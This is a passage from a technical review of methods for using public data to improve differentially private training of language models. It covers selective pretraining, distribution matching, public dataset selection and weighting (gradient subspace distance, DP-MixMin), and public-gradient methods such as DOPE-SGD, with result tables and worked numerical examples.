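The F1 score is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it measures how well the classifier separates private passages from public ones. The method needs the classifier to rank the public passages by their similarity to the private text. The private text in this experiment was email, which a classifier could probably tell from web pages by the greetings and sign-offs. The direct evidence on the ranking is modest. Of the 100 most common nouns in the emails, 28 were also among the 100 most common in OpenWebText, and 39 were among the 100 most common in the 10% of OpenWebText that the classifier ranked highest.

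### What selective pretraining gained

The emails came from the energy company Enron, whose employees' mail is public. Yu and colleagues chose them because they resemble private data for which suitable pretraining text is hard to find. They split the mail into about 70,000 sequences of 256 tokens and trained on 80% of them. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, not to all of an employee's mail.

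They compared models pretrained on the selected slice, about 15% of OpenWebText, with models pretrained on a random slice of the same size. The table gives the share of next words each model predicted correctly after private fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Random slice | Selected slice | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 32.8% | 33.8% | 1.0 |
| 45 million | 35.0% | 36.1% | 1.1 |
| 82 million | 36.5% | 37.5% | 1.0 |
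| 124 million | 37.2% | 38.4% | 1.2 |
| 355 million | 38.4% | 39.4% | 1.0 |

Accuracy varied by no more than 0.04 points across five repeated runs, so the gains are not noise. Gaining a point of accuracy from model size alone takes a much larger model. The 82-million-parameter model with selected text slightly beat the 124-million one with random text, and the 124-million model with selected text equalled the 355-million one with random text. The gains were similar at every privacy budget tested between ε = 2.3 and ε = 10.9.

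Training on the private text still mattered more than model size. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters but was not trained on the emails, did worse than the much smaller models that were fine-tuned on them.

In this table, selected text beats a random slice by about one point at every model size. Small models gain most only in the comparison with the whole corpus. They cannot make use of the other 85% of OpenWebText, so leaving it out does not hurt them. A larger model can learn from the extra text, and this eventually makes up for its poorer match to the private text. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026), which weights whole datasets rather than single passages, points out that by 355 million parameters the selected 15% and the full corpus gave the same perplexity. Selection did not save pretraining time either,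 because every model trained for the same 100,000 steps.

Selection helped less without DP. This makes sense if noisy fine-tuning moves a model only a short way from its starting point, because the starting point and the text used to train it then matter more.

The second set of experiments used two tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: MNLI, the sentence-inference task, and SST-2, which involves classifying sentences as positive or negative. The models were versions of BERT with 5 to 44 million parameters, and the public corpus was about 3.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and books. The total privacy budget was ε = 4. Here the baseline was pretraining on the whole corpus.

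| Task | Gain for the 5-million model | Gain for the 44-million model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |
| MNLI | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |

A 25-million-parameter model trained on selected text matched or beat the 44-million-parameter baselines, which included DistilBERT, a compact model trained to imitate BERT, and the best earlier attempt to compress BERT under DP. Selection helped more on SST-2 than on MNLI, probably because Wikipedia and books are a poorer match for SST-2, which left more room for improvement. It raised the overlap in common nouns from 25 to 40 on SST-2, but only from 44 to 51 on MNLI. Model size alone also doesn't predict the gains on these tasks, since the smaller model benefited more on one and less on the other.

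Yu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, report that an industrial text-prediction model trained with their framework now serves many applications. They say users accept more suggestions from a smaller model because it answers faster, but they give no figures. They acknowledge the main drawback, which is that the developer has to pretrain a new model for each target and cannot start from a downloaded one. That one-time expense is negligible for a model that answers billions of queries, but probably not for a hospital with one small task.

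### Distribution matching: the half-trained model chooses its own text

A keyboard developer who trains by federated learning has no central pile of private text to show a classifier, but does have a partly trained private model. Wang and colleagues use that model to score public text. Their method takes the private users, a public corpus and a large public language model, and produces a small private model in five steps:

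1. Start the small model from random parameters and run half of the private rounds, 800 out of 1,600.
2. Run every public document through this model and through LaMDA, the large public model (a version with two billion parameters). Record the average log-probability per token that each gives the document.
3. Add the two numbers, sort the documents by the sum, and keep the top 0.08%.
4. Train the small model on these documents without noise.
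5. Run the remaining 800 private rounds.

They call step 4 public mid-training. Scoring documents with the half-trained model is post-processing, so it costs nothing extra.

Step 3 assumes that a good document should be likely under both models. To check this, the team took 10,000 texts each from Stack Overflow and the news part of C4 and measured their perplexity under LaMDA and under a small model fitted closely to Stack Overflow without noise. The Stack Overflow texts clustered at low perplexity under both models, while the news texts were spread widely and had higher perplexity on average. The other reason for using both scores comes from the formula for averaging a biased public estimate with a noisy private one.

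Step 4 uses knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. In ordinary training, the small model learns only from the token that actually came next, such as "down" after "talks broke". Distillation also gives it LaMDA's ten most probable tokens at that position, with their probabilities. Each position then carries more information, so the small model needs less text. The two models must split text into the same tokens, which is another reason to use LaMDA's tokenizer.

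The table gives accuracy on the Stack Overflow test set after all 1,600 private rounds, for an LSTM and a small transformer.

| Public text | When | LSTM, ε = 1.77 | LSTM, ε = 18.71 | Transformer, ε = 1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.68% | 28.87% | 23.98% |
| All of the C4 news | before | 28.01% | 30.70% | 28.05% |
| Random 1%, distilled | before | 28.68% | 31.13% | 27.75% |
| Random 0.08%, distilled | before | 26.18% | 29.53% | 25.31% |
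| Chosen 0.08%, distilled | halfway | 28.01% | 30.63% | 27.17% |

At ε = 1.77, the LSTM reached the same accuracy with 0.08% of the corpus as with all of it, and training on the public data took a few hours on one graphics processor instead of more than a week. The transformer's accuracy was about 0.9 points lower with the 0.08% subset than with the full corpus.

Public training on a random 1% of the news, with distillation, gave the highest LSTM accuracy and took about a day. Distribution matching therefore saves time rather than improving the model. The total saving is smaller than the difference in training times, because LaMDA still has to score the entire corpus. A developer training many small models for different applications could reuse LaMDA's scores and repeat only the scoring by the small private model, which takes less compute.

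### When to stop for public training

Wang and colleagues varied when the public stage began. The figures in the next table come from a separate development set, with the LSTM at ε = 1.77. Comparing the random-text runs, which also tested the two-phase hypothesis, with runs on chosen text helps separate two effects.

| Private rounds before public training | Random text | Chosen text | Gain from choosing |
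|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.41% | no private model to choose with | – |
| 400 | 26.43% | 27.08% | 0.65 |
| 800 | 26.73% | 27.73% | 1.00 |
| 1,200 | 25.20% | 26.40% | 1.20 |
| 1,600 | – | 18.40% | – |

The gain from selecting public documents grows with the number of private rounds before the selection, as expected if a better-trained private model selects documents better. But final accuracy falls when the public stage comes after the halfway point of training. The public stage shifts the model towards news text, and with 400 private rounds left, the later training only partly reverses that shift.

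Public training clearly hurts accuracy when no private rounds follow it. A model that did all its private training first and its public training last reached 18.40% accuracy, below the 20.48% of a model that never saw public text and only about 1.5 points above a model pretrained on the whole news corpus with no private training. The noise-free public steps had overwritten most of what the model learned in 1,600 noisy private rounds, even though the private model had helped pick the public text. The same thing happened at ε = 18.71, where accuracy was 30.37% with public training at the halfway point and 19.34% with public training at the end.

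Dropping LaMDA's score from the ranking had a much smaller effect, always under half a point, so most of the benefit of selecting documents comes from the private model. At ε = 18.71 the transformer did slightly better without LaMDA's score, which may be another sign of drift. LaMDA gives higher scores to text that is typical of public writing, which could move the selection away from the target once the private model is accurate enough to rank documents without it, but the differences are too small to be sure.

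### Should the public score be added or subtracted?

A classifier that ranks documents by r, the ratio of private to public likelihood, in effect subtracts the public log-probability from the private one, while distribution matching adds the two. Subtraction has the stronger theoretical justification when the aim is to make the selected text resemble the target, because r is also the ratio used in instance weighting. Ranking by the sum favours text that is easy to predict, some of which is boilerplate.

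*Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* describes how Google's keyboard team filtered C4, with a first filter that uses no private data. The team used a large language model to classify each document by whether people were likely to discuss its topic on their phones, which cut the corpus from 782 to 136 gigabytes. They pretrained the keyboard model on each version and, before any private training, tested it on real users' typing. Filtering raised next-word accuracy from 11.8% to 14.3% in the United States and from 4.4% to 4.9% in India. The relative gain was smaller in India, perhaps because the large language model's classifications fit American users' typing better.

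The second filter used a keyboard model that had already been privately trained, starting from a public model. It kept a document only if the privately trained model scored it higher than the public model did and gave it an average log-probability of at least −5. It also dropped documents with too many unknown words. The filter kept 19% of a mixture of filtered web text and chat written by a language model, and raised accuracy for American users from 14.5% to 15.1%.

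A made-up example shows why the rule needs both conditions. The scores are average log-probabilities per token, so a score closer to zero means the text is more likely.

| Document | Private model | Public model | Sum | Difference | Google's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website boilerplate | −3.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | drop |
| Plans for the weekend | −3.5 | −4.8 | −8.3 | +1.3 | keep |
| Garbled list of codes | −8.0 | −10.0 | −18.0 | +2.0 | drop |

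Ranking by the sum puts the boilerplate first. Ranking by the difference alone puts the garbled list first, because both models give it a probability near zero and the private model's happens to be slightly higher. The floor of −5 removes the list.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, fitted the rule to evidence instead of choosing it by hand. Their task was correcting typing mistakes on phones. They had ten error-correction models that Google had already tried on live users, so they knew how often people clicked on and accepted each model's corrections. They then looked for a weighting of the test examples that would make offline scores predict those live results. The weight of an example is

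w = 0.01 + 1.99 · σ(a · S_private + b · S_public + c),

where the S terms are the average log-probabilities under two small models and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second model is the first one after private fine-tuning on users' data at ε < 10. The best fit was a = 40.64, b = −30.44 and c = −1.59, so the public score counts against an example. Applied to the table above, the fitted formula gives the weekend plans a weight of 1.82 and the other two documents 0.01, the minimum.

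The negative sign contradicts the sum that Wang and colleagues used, but their public scorer was a far larger model, and they added its score to steady a very noisy private model. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the same small model, where subtracting cancels the quirks that both versions share. Ten models are also few for fitting even a three-parameter rule. On a second set of five models, the fitted weights predicted live results slightly better than equal weights did, and Google's earlier keep-or-drop filter did much worse than either, so a hand-made rule that works for one product can mislead in another.

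The team then discarded the half of its synthetic examples with the lowest weights and used the rest to fine-tune a phone-sized version of Gemini. In live tests, the new model improved measures such as click-through and acceptance rates by 2.5% to 7.2% relative to the old one. The new model was also trained with far more data, larger batches and an extra training stage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the selection.

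Neither project adopted public mid-training. The keyboard team considered it but decided it would complicate the standard production pipeline and need specialised privacy accounting. The team used its second filter only to build a better public dataset, and did not run another round of private training on the same users' data.

### What each method assumes and where it fails

Nobody seems to have compared selective pretraining and distribution matching on the same task, and their experiments differ in almost every respect.

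| | Selective pretraining | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| What judges the public text | a separate classifier | the half-trained small model and a large public model |
| Extra privacy cost | ε = 0.7 out of 7.3 | none |
| Order of training | public, private | private, public, private |
| Privacy unit in the tests | one passage of 256 tokens | one user |
| Compared with the whole corpus | better for small models, equal at 355 million parameters | equal for the LSTM, slightly worse for the transformer |

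The classifier suits a developer who holds the private text in one place. It never has to run on a phone, so it can be much larger than the final model, and telling two kinds of text apart takes far less private signal than learning to predict words. Distribution matching works in federated learning without extra infrastructure, but it scores public documents with a very small model that is only halfway through noisy training. With a small population, the noise is larger and the scores are worse, just when the developer most needs the public text. A large public model's score can compensate a little, as it did at ε = 1.77.

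Both methods fail in the same way when the public corpus contains nothing like the target, because they still rank some documents first. If a hospital ranks news articles by their resemblance to discharge notes, no article will read like "pt c/o SOB x3d", the shorthand for a patient who has complained of shortness of breath for three days. Some articles will still come first, perhaps because they are short or full of numbers. Pretraining on them would give up the variety of the full corpus for little benefit. The classifier's F1 score would not reveal the problem, since it would be close to 100% because notes and news are so easy to tell apart.

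The raw scores are more useful as a warning, and checking them uses no extra privacy budget. If even the best public passages score close to zero, the corpus contains no good match. Google's filter gives the same information because it applies a fixed standard and can reject almost everything. It kept 52% of the chat written by a language model but only 12% of the web text, although that web text had already passed the first filter. Better ranking cannot fix this because most of C4 does not look much like what people type on their phones.

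Selection can also fail users who write differently from the rest, and this failure is harder to see. Both methods learn what is typical of the private data as a whole, and clipping and noise make rare patterns the hardest to learn. If 2% of an email service's users write about farming, a selected slice could easily contain less about farming than a random slice would, and the small model would start private training knowing less of those users' vocabulary. Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report averages over all test text, which would hide such a loss. A developer could check for it by comparing the selected and random slices separately for each group of users, but those measurements use private data and therefore some of the privacy budget.

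## Choosing and weighting whole public datasets

A developer can often choose among ready-made public datasets, such as court opinions, patents and forum posts, instead of filtering one corpus document by document. The direct way to compare them is to pretrain a model on each, fine-tune every model privately and keep the one that predicts held-out private text best. But fine-tuning the models and choosing the best one both use the private data, so each extra candidate adds to the privacy loss as well as the computation. To reduce both, researchers have proposed measuring how close each public dataset is to the private one, or learning how much weight each dataset should get.

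### Gradient subspace distance

Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, compare datasets by the gradients they produce. Their method needs one batch of private examples and one batch from each public dataset:

1. Give all the examples random labels and run them through the same model at its starting parameters, computing each example's gradient.
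2. For each batch, find the k directions that account for most of the gradients.
3. Measure the k angles θ₁, …, θₖ between the private and the public set of directions, and combine them as √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ).

With k = 1, two directions 30 degrees apart have a distance of 0.5, and identical directions have a distance of 0. A small distance means the private gradients lie mostly in directions that can also be found from the public data. This matters most when the developer restricts the noisy updates to the public directions. Gu and colleagues prove that this restriction loses at most √2 · s₁ · d + sₖ₊₁ of the private signal. Here d is the distance, s₁ is the size of the private gradients along their strongest direction, and sₖ₊₁ is what would be lost even when using the private data's own best k directions.

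The experiments tested the method only on images. In one, the private task was to detect disease in chest X-rays, and public images determined the directions of the noisy updates. The score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Public images | Distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the same X-ray set | 0.15 | 69.0% |
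| Another chest X-ray collection | 0.36 | 66.6% |
| None | – | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.55 | 48.8% |

The ranking by distance matched the ranking by AUC, and the most distant images did serious harm. But the distance does not show whether the closest dataset is worth using. Handwritten digits were 0.50 from a set of clothing pictures, almost as far as CIFAR-100 was from the X-rays, yet they raised accuracy on the clothing from 79.8% to 83.9%. A developer still needs a baseline without public data to check whether a dataset helps.

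An unsuitable public dataset does less harm when it only sets the starting point for private training. Gu and colleagues also tried a second phase of pretraining, in which they trained a small part of a downloaded pretrained model on a chosen public dataset and then fine-tuned that part privately. On photographs of skin lesions, using 300 public images from the same collection raised the AUC from 85.4% to 87.1%. Images from another skin collection barely raised it, and the least suitable dataset lowered it by only half a point.

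To save computation, they also measured distances with a "probe" network of about 30,000 parameters. It usually ranked the datasets in the same order as the large models did. But for the skin lesions with a vision transformer, it ranked CIFAR-100 closer than chest X-rays, even though the X-rays gave the better model.

### What the distance misses

All the reported distances are computed without privacy noise. Gu and colleagues argue that one batch exposes little and that researchers usually ignore the privacy loss from tuning. Choosing one of four datasets reveals far less than ranking millions of public images, the step that leaked badly in the curation attacks. But the choice still uses private data, and the stated guarantee does not cover that use.

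They also describe a DP version, which finds the private directions with a noisy method, but did not test it experimentally. Their accuracy proof covers only k = 1 and requires a number of private examples proportional to the number of parameters. At ε = 1, with every other quantity at its most favourable value, the proof requires about 50 examples per parameter to estimate the distance to within 0.5, or 1.5 million examples for the probe network. An error of 0.5 is too large to separate the datasets in the table. The method may work with fewer examples than the proof requires.

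Chen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the distance depends only on the inputs, because the labels are random. Two public datasets that contain the same X-rays, one labeled for pneumonia and the other for an enlarged heart, are at the same distance from any private task. They got no meaningful results when they tried the method on such datasets.

Public text collections rarely share the same documents, so this case is less common for language models. A similar problem could still arise because random labels would replace the actual next words. The distance could then reflect differences in topic and vocabulary but not cases where the same context leads to different continuations, which is the hardest mismatch to repair.

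The method also picks a single dataset, although a mixture may be better than any one of them.

### Mixing datasets by averaging predictions

The direct way to find the best mixture is to train a model on each candidate mixture and test it on the target. *MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) avoids this repeated training in a setting without privacy.

Suppose that a perfect model of forum posts gives a certain text probability 0.02, and a perfect model of patents gives it 0.005. A perfect model of a half-and-half mixture must then give it 0.0125, the average of the two. Nobody has to train that third model to know its prediction. With k sources, the best weights λ₁, …, λₖ therefore minimise

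average over target texts of −log(λ₁f₁ + … + λₖfₖ),

where fᵢ is the probability that the model of source i gives to the text. The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. This function is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms, so small steps downhill lead to the best weights.

When the task is to predict labels from inputs, the shortcut requires every source to have the same input distribution. Gradient subspace distance requires nearly the opposite, sources with different inputs. Text generation meets the shortcut's condition automatically because the model predicts the whole text.

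Real models are not perfect, so Thudi and colleagues trained a proxy model for each source, using little computing. The proxies were too weak to average into a good model, but training a new model with the source weights they gave worked well. For language models of 410 million parameters, finding the weights took 0.15% of the computing used for training, and the average log-loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by 1% to 5%. Thudi and colleagues leave open why such poor proxies are good enough.

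### Learning the weights privately

Chen and colleagues adapted this method to private targets under the name DP-MixMin. It has five steps:

1. Train a proxy on each public dataset.
2. Set aside a slice of the private data and record the probability that each proxy gives to each text in it.
3. Start with equal weights and improve them with DP-SGD.
4. Pretrain a new model on the public datasets, mixed according to the final weights.
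5. Fine-tune this model with DP on the rest of the private data.

In step 3, the gradient has only one entry per source. For the text in the earlier example, the entries at equal weights are −0.02/0.0125 = −1.6 for forum posts and −0.4 for patents. The update multiplies each weight by e^(−step size × entry), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With a step size of 0.5 and no noise, the weight on forum posts rises from 50% to 65%.

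The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so noise on 16 weights is almost 5,000 times shorter than noise of the same strength on a model with 355 million parameters. Data from a few dozen people can therefore be enough to learn the weights, though it is far too little to train a language model.

Steps 3 and 5 use different people's data, so each can have the full privacy budget. However, splitting the data this way leaves fewer people's data for fine-tuning.

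### Why searching for a mixture costs more

One alternative is to draw random mixtures, train a model on each and privately select the best. Under the standard analysis of private selection, ε grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of sources, so ε grows roughly linearly with the number of sources.

If the best mixture of k sources puts at least 90% of the weight on one source, a uniformly random mixture has a 0.1^(k−1) chance of putting that much weight on the same source. That is one in ten for two sources and one in 10¹⁵ for sixteen. The ε that random search needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, so it grows in proportion to k. Chen and colleagues prove that for some mixing problems, reaching a fixed small error by random search needs ε to grow at least in proportion to k. For the convex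 objective, ε needs to grow only like √k. In a test on up to 1,000 image sources, the error at a fixed ε grew as k^0.49, very close to √k.

The lower bound for random search applies to the worst case, but if the best mixture is nearly even, many random mixtures will be close to it. The comparison also assumes near-perfect models of each source, and the proxies are less accurate than that.

### Results on emails and mathematical text

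Chen and colleagues used 16 sources from the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. Their proxies were 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models, each trained on about 45 million tokens. They pretrained the final model, a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, from scratch on 7.1 billion tokens.

The first target was about 80,000 emails sent by 148 Enron employees, with a privacy guarantee that covers everything each person wrote. This is stricter than the guarantee Yu and colleagues used on Enron mail, which covers single passages. The table gives perplexity after private fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. Both the learned mixture and the random search used 30% of the private data to choose the weights.

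| Pretraining mixture | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (DP-MixMin) | 16.78 | 16.44 | 15.71 |
| Equal weights | 19.88 | 19.18 | 18.24 |
| Best of several random mixtures | 20.46 | 19.72 | 18.72 |

At ε = 1, the learned mixture had 16% lower perplexity than equal weights. It also had lower perplexity than equal weights did at ε = 5, so learning the mixture helped more than a fivefold increase in the privacy budget. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.55 and 1.1, well below the gains.

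The second target was OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with a privacy guarantee for each document. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 documents and used 10% of the private data to set the weights. At ε = 1, the perplexity was 12.22, compared with 14.05 for equal weights.

These reductions are 5% or 6% of the average log-loss, close to the 1% to 5% that Thudi and colleagues found without any private data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better mixing in general rather than from anything specific to private training.

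On OpenWebMath, a larger privacy budget barely helped the equal-weight model, whose perplexity was 14.05 at ε = 1 and 14.02 at ε = 5, so noise was evidently not what limited it. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers and the output layer, because their GPUs ran out of memory. The other layers stayed as the public text had trained them, so reducing the noise could not improve them. Protecting single documents also needs fairly little noise even at ε = 1, because there were tens of thousands of them and each batch held 500. On Enron, where the noise had to hide a whole person among fewer than 150, the equal-weight model improved by 8% over the same range.

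Fine-tuning only part of the model probably makes the mixture look more important than it would otherwise be, since a model that can change only a little depends heavily on its starting point. Chen and colleagues do not report perplexity before fine-tuning or after fine-tuning every layer, so the size of this effect is unknown. The models are also small by current standards. A developer would more likely download a strong open model than pretrain one from scratch, and would most naturally use a learned mixture in a second phase of pretraining, like the one Gu and colleagues tried on images.

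### How strong the baselines are

The random search did worse than equal weights, even though it got at least as much computing as DP-MixMin. It also selected the winner without any noise, so a truly private search would have done even worse. The best mixture found without privacy is about as concentrated as an even split between two or three of the 16 sources, while a random mixture is typically as spread out as an even split between eight or nine. A few random draws are therefore unlikely to come close to the best mixture.

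Equal weighting is a weak baseline because most of the pretraining goes to sources that get almost no weight in the best mixture. It gets weaker as the number of sources grows. When Thudi and colleagues combined ten chemistry datasets, learned weights did about as well as simple pooling. As they added more datasets, the learned mixture improved and the pooled one got worse.

A mixture picked by a person would be a more demanding baseline. Chen and colleagues also tested DP-MixMin on chest X-rays, with 14 public sources that contained the same images labeled for different conditions. Their largest gain at ε = 1 was in detecting an enlarged heart, where the AUC was 0.87 with learned weights and 0.71 with equal weights. One of the public sources was labeled for that condition, so a developer could have picked it by name without using any privacy budget. Someone who wants a model for email would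 probably give conversational text more weight than patents, but the language experiments do not include a hand-picked mixture.

### How much private data the weights need

On Enron, setting aside more data to choose the weights lowered perplexity. At ε = 1, perplexity was 17.97 with 10% of the data set aside, 17.52 with 20% and 16.78 with 30%. At 10%, however, the standard deviation across runs was 2.7, larger than the gain over equal weights.

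Chen and colleagues also compared the private weights with those learned without noise. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. Equal weights score 0.40, so if the private weights score lower, the developer would have done better to use equal weights.

| ε | 6 people | 12 people | about 35 people | 59 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
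| 1 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weights get worse quickly as ε shrinks. With 12 people, they are excellent at ε = 2 and useless at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.2, even 59 people gave only 0.44. The update multiplies the weights by exponentials, so heavy noise can put nearly all the weight on the wrong source, which is worse than weighting the sources equally.

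Chen and colleagues offer a rule for sizing the slice in advance. To get within α of the best achievable loss, it should contain at least

max(4/α², 2√(k · ln(1/δ))/(εα))

people or records, depending on the privacy unit. With 16 sources, α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives 400 at ε = 1 and about 540 at ε = 0.5. The rule leaves out constants and appears cautious, since about 35 people were enough on Enron at ε = 1. In applying it to OpenWebMath, Chen and colleagues count 2.8 million tokens as separate examples, although the guarantee protects whole documents. Counted as at most 5,000 documents, the expected error is about 0.014 instead of the 0.001 they state.

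### Predicting whether a source will help

DP-MixMin trains a proxy on each source, so every source must already be available. Kovačević and colleagues address the earlier decision of whether to obtain a dataset. Their regression method gives each source its own correction. They prove that its target error approaches the value given by their formula as the numbers of records and features grow in proportion. The formula adds a bias, which depends on how far each source differs from the target, and a variance, which depends on noise and sample sizes.

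The simplest case, estimating a single average, shows how these quantities trade off. Suppose the target has 100 records with noise variance 1 per record, so its estimate has an expected squared error of 0.01. A source with n records, noise variance s² per record and a typical squared difference r² from the target gives an estimate with error r² + s²/n. By the earlier averaging formula, the best combination of two estimates with errors a and b has error ab/(a + b). Suppose also that s² is 5, of which 4 is privacy noise.

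| Source | Records | r² | Source's own error | Combined with target | Combined, without privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and distant | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
| Small and close | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0060 | 0.0038 | 0.0017 |

The smaller source is more useful because it is closer, and extra records cannot reduce the mismatch error r². Privacy noise more than doubles the closer source's combined error but hardly affects the distant source's, which comes almost entirely from the mismatch.

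Kovačević and colleagues also derive the best settings. The penalty on a source's correction should be inversely proportional to r², which keeps the correction small for a source that differs little from the target. With these settings, no other method has a lower expected error if the true coefficients and the differences between sources follow normal distributions of known size. Under these assumptions, adding a source therefore cannot raise the expected error, because the best settings reduce a useless source's influence to almost nothing.

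Adding sources in order of predicted benefit gave modest gains, better than random choice but well short of the best possible. In the law-school test, the target was one group of schools with 100 training records, and the sources were other groups with moderate privacy noise. The first source chosen this way reduced the error by 1.6%, compared with 1.0% for a random choice and 2.5% for the best choice in hindsight. On Beijing house prices, the figures were 2.0%, 1.6% and 3.3%, and the difference from random choice was within the margin of error.

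Applying the theory to public pretraining raises two difficulties. First, the noise has to be in the target instead of the sources, which the formulas allow if it is added to the target's answers. For example, if a private target has total noise variance 5 and a clean public source has variance 1, each public record would get five times the weight of a private one. Second, DP-SGD adds noise to gradients instead of answers, so the formula is only a rough guide.

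The second difficulty is that the summary statistics include how far each source's answers differ from the target's. The team estimated these statistics without noise from a separate half of the data. When the target is private, measuring the difference uses privacy budget. It is also much harder for a language model with millions of parameters than for these regressions, which had at most 38 features.

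## Using public data inside the private training steps

Developers usually pretrain on public data, then use only private gradients in later steps. Several methods instead keep using public data, computing a fresh gradient on it at every private step. Depending on the method, they add this gradient to the private one, clip private gradients around it, use it to reshape the update, or use it to guide training that needs no private gradients.

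The public gradient uses no privacy budget in any of these methods. It depends indirectly on the private data because training computes it at the model's current parameters. Those parameters came out of earlier noisy steps, so the post-processing rule covers the gradient. The guarantee protects only the people in the private set. A poor match between the public and private text harms the model's quality but does not weaken the guarantee.

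### Adding public gradients to the noisy private ones

The simplest rule takes a weighted average of the two gradients:

θ_new = θ − η · [α · (g + b) + (1 − α) · p].

Here θ is the vector of parameters, η the learning rate, g the average of the clipped private gradients, b the privacy noise and p the average public gradient. With α = 1, this is ordinary DP-SGD. With α = 0.8, the noise shrinks by a fifth. If p points the same way as g, the useful part of the update keeps its full size. If p points elsewhere, it biases every step towards the public text, and adding more private data does not remove this bias.

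Amid, Ganesh and colleagues tested this rule in *Public Data-Assisted Mirror Descent for Private Model Training* (2022), using a small LSTM on Stack Overflow with user-level privacy at ε = 8.32. They treated the data of 100 users, 0.03% of the total, as public.

| Training | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Private data only | 18.52% | 116.21 |
| Public pretraining, then private gradients | 21.20% | 85.03 |
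| Public pretraining, then both gradients | 21.77% | 80.51 |

Pretraining accounts for 87% of the total fall in perplexity, and keeping the public gradient in the private steps accounts for the rest. The pattern is the same on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. At ε = 1.71, the test losses correspond to perplexities of 261 without public data, 206 with pretraining, and 199 with both pretraining and the public gradient.

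The public data in these tests matched the private data very closely because it came from the same forum and partly from the same authors. The 100 public users consisted of surplus posts by people who had written more than 256 examples and whose other posts stayed in the private set.

### Clipping private gradients around a public one

DP-SGD has to choose between two harms. A small clipping norm distorts long gradients, while a large one requires more noise. Nasr, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *Effectively Using Public Data in Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, ease this conflict with a method called DOPE-SGD, which clips the difference between each private gradient and a public estimate. One step works as follows:

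1. Draw a batch of B private examples and a batch of public ones.
2. Compute the average public gradient p.
3. Compute the gradient g of each private example and replace it with p + (g − p) · C / max(C, ‖g − p‖).
4. Sum the results, add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
5. Multiply by the learning rate η and subtract from the parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with clipping norm C = 1, noise multiplier σ = 1, batch size B = 2 and learning rate η = 0.1. The public gradient is (3, 4), and the two private gradients are (3.3, 4.4) and (3, 6). The first differs from the public gradient by (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The second differs by (0, 2), which clipping shortens to (0, 1). Adding the public gradient back gives (3.3, 4.4) and (3, 5), and their sum is (6.3, 9.4). If the noise is (0.4, −0.6), the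 noisy sum is (6.7, 8.8) and the average is (3.35, 4.4). The step lowers the first parameter by 0.335 and the second by 0.44. Without clipping or noise, the average would have been (3.15, 5.2).

DP-SGD with the same clipping norm would shorten both private gradients to length 1. Their average would be about (0.52, 0.85), and the noise would be just as large. To leave both gradients intact, DP-SGD would need a clipping norm of 6.7 and therefore 6.7 times as much noise.

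Each private example can affect only its own clipped difference, which has length at most C, so noise proportional to C hides the example's effect. The proof assumes a fixed batch size. When random sampling makes the batch size vary, removing an example also removes one copy of p from the sum, so an implementation should add p exactly B times, whatever the actual batch size.

If private gradients can have length L but always lie within a distance r of a known centre, clipping at r around that centre trains the same model as DP-SGD with clipping norm L and reduces the bound on ε to r/L of its value. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not satisfy this condition.

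Out-of-domain public data can make the step worse than having no public data. If the public gradient in the example were (−3, 4), clipping would limit each private gradient's correction to a length of 1. The average before noise would be about (−2.03, 4.19), which would move the first parameter the wrong way. Nasr and colleagues saw such a loss of accuracy on images, so they also clipped the public gradient, to a length λ. With λ = 1, the public gradient shrinks to (−0.6, 0.8) and the average becomes (0.05, 1.55), which at least has the right signs. As λ approaches zero, the method approaches DP-SGD.

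### What DOPE-SGD gained on text

The language test used a small BERT-style model trained from scratch on about 60,000 WikiText-2 sequences of 35 tokens, with 4% of them treated as public. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence individually, which is a very small privacy unit. The table gives test perplexity.

| ε | Private data only | Public pretraining, then DP-SGD | DOPE-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
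| 1 | 240 | 221 | 198 |
| 2 | 220 | 206 | 184 |
| 4 | 210 | 183 | 177 |
| 6 | 190 | 167 | 156 |

A model trained on only the public 4% also had a perplexity of 240. At ε = 1, the two datasets were therefore equally useful alone, and using both was clearly better.

The results in the DOPE-SGD column reflect other changes besides the new clipping rule. Nasr and colleagues also mixed public examples into the training batches, which lowers each private example's chance of entering a batch of a given size. They then combined many of the models produced late in training. This uses no extra privacy budget because the standard analysis already assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate model.

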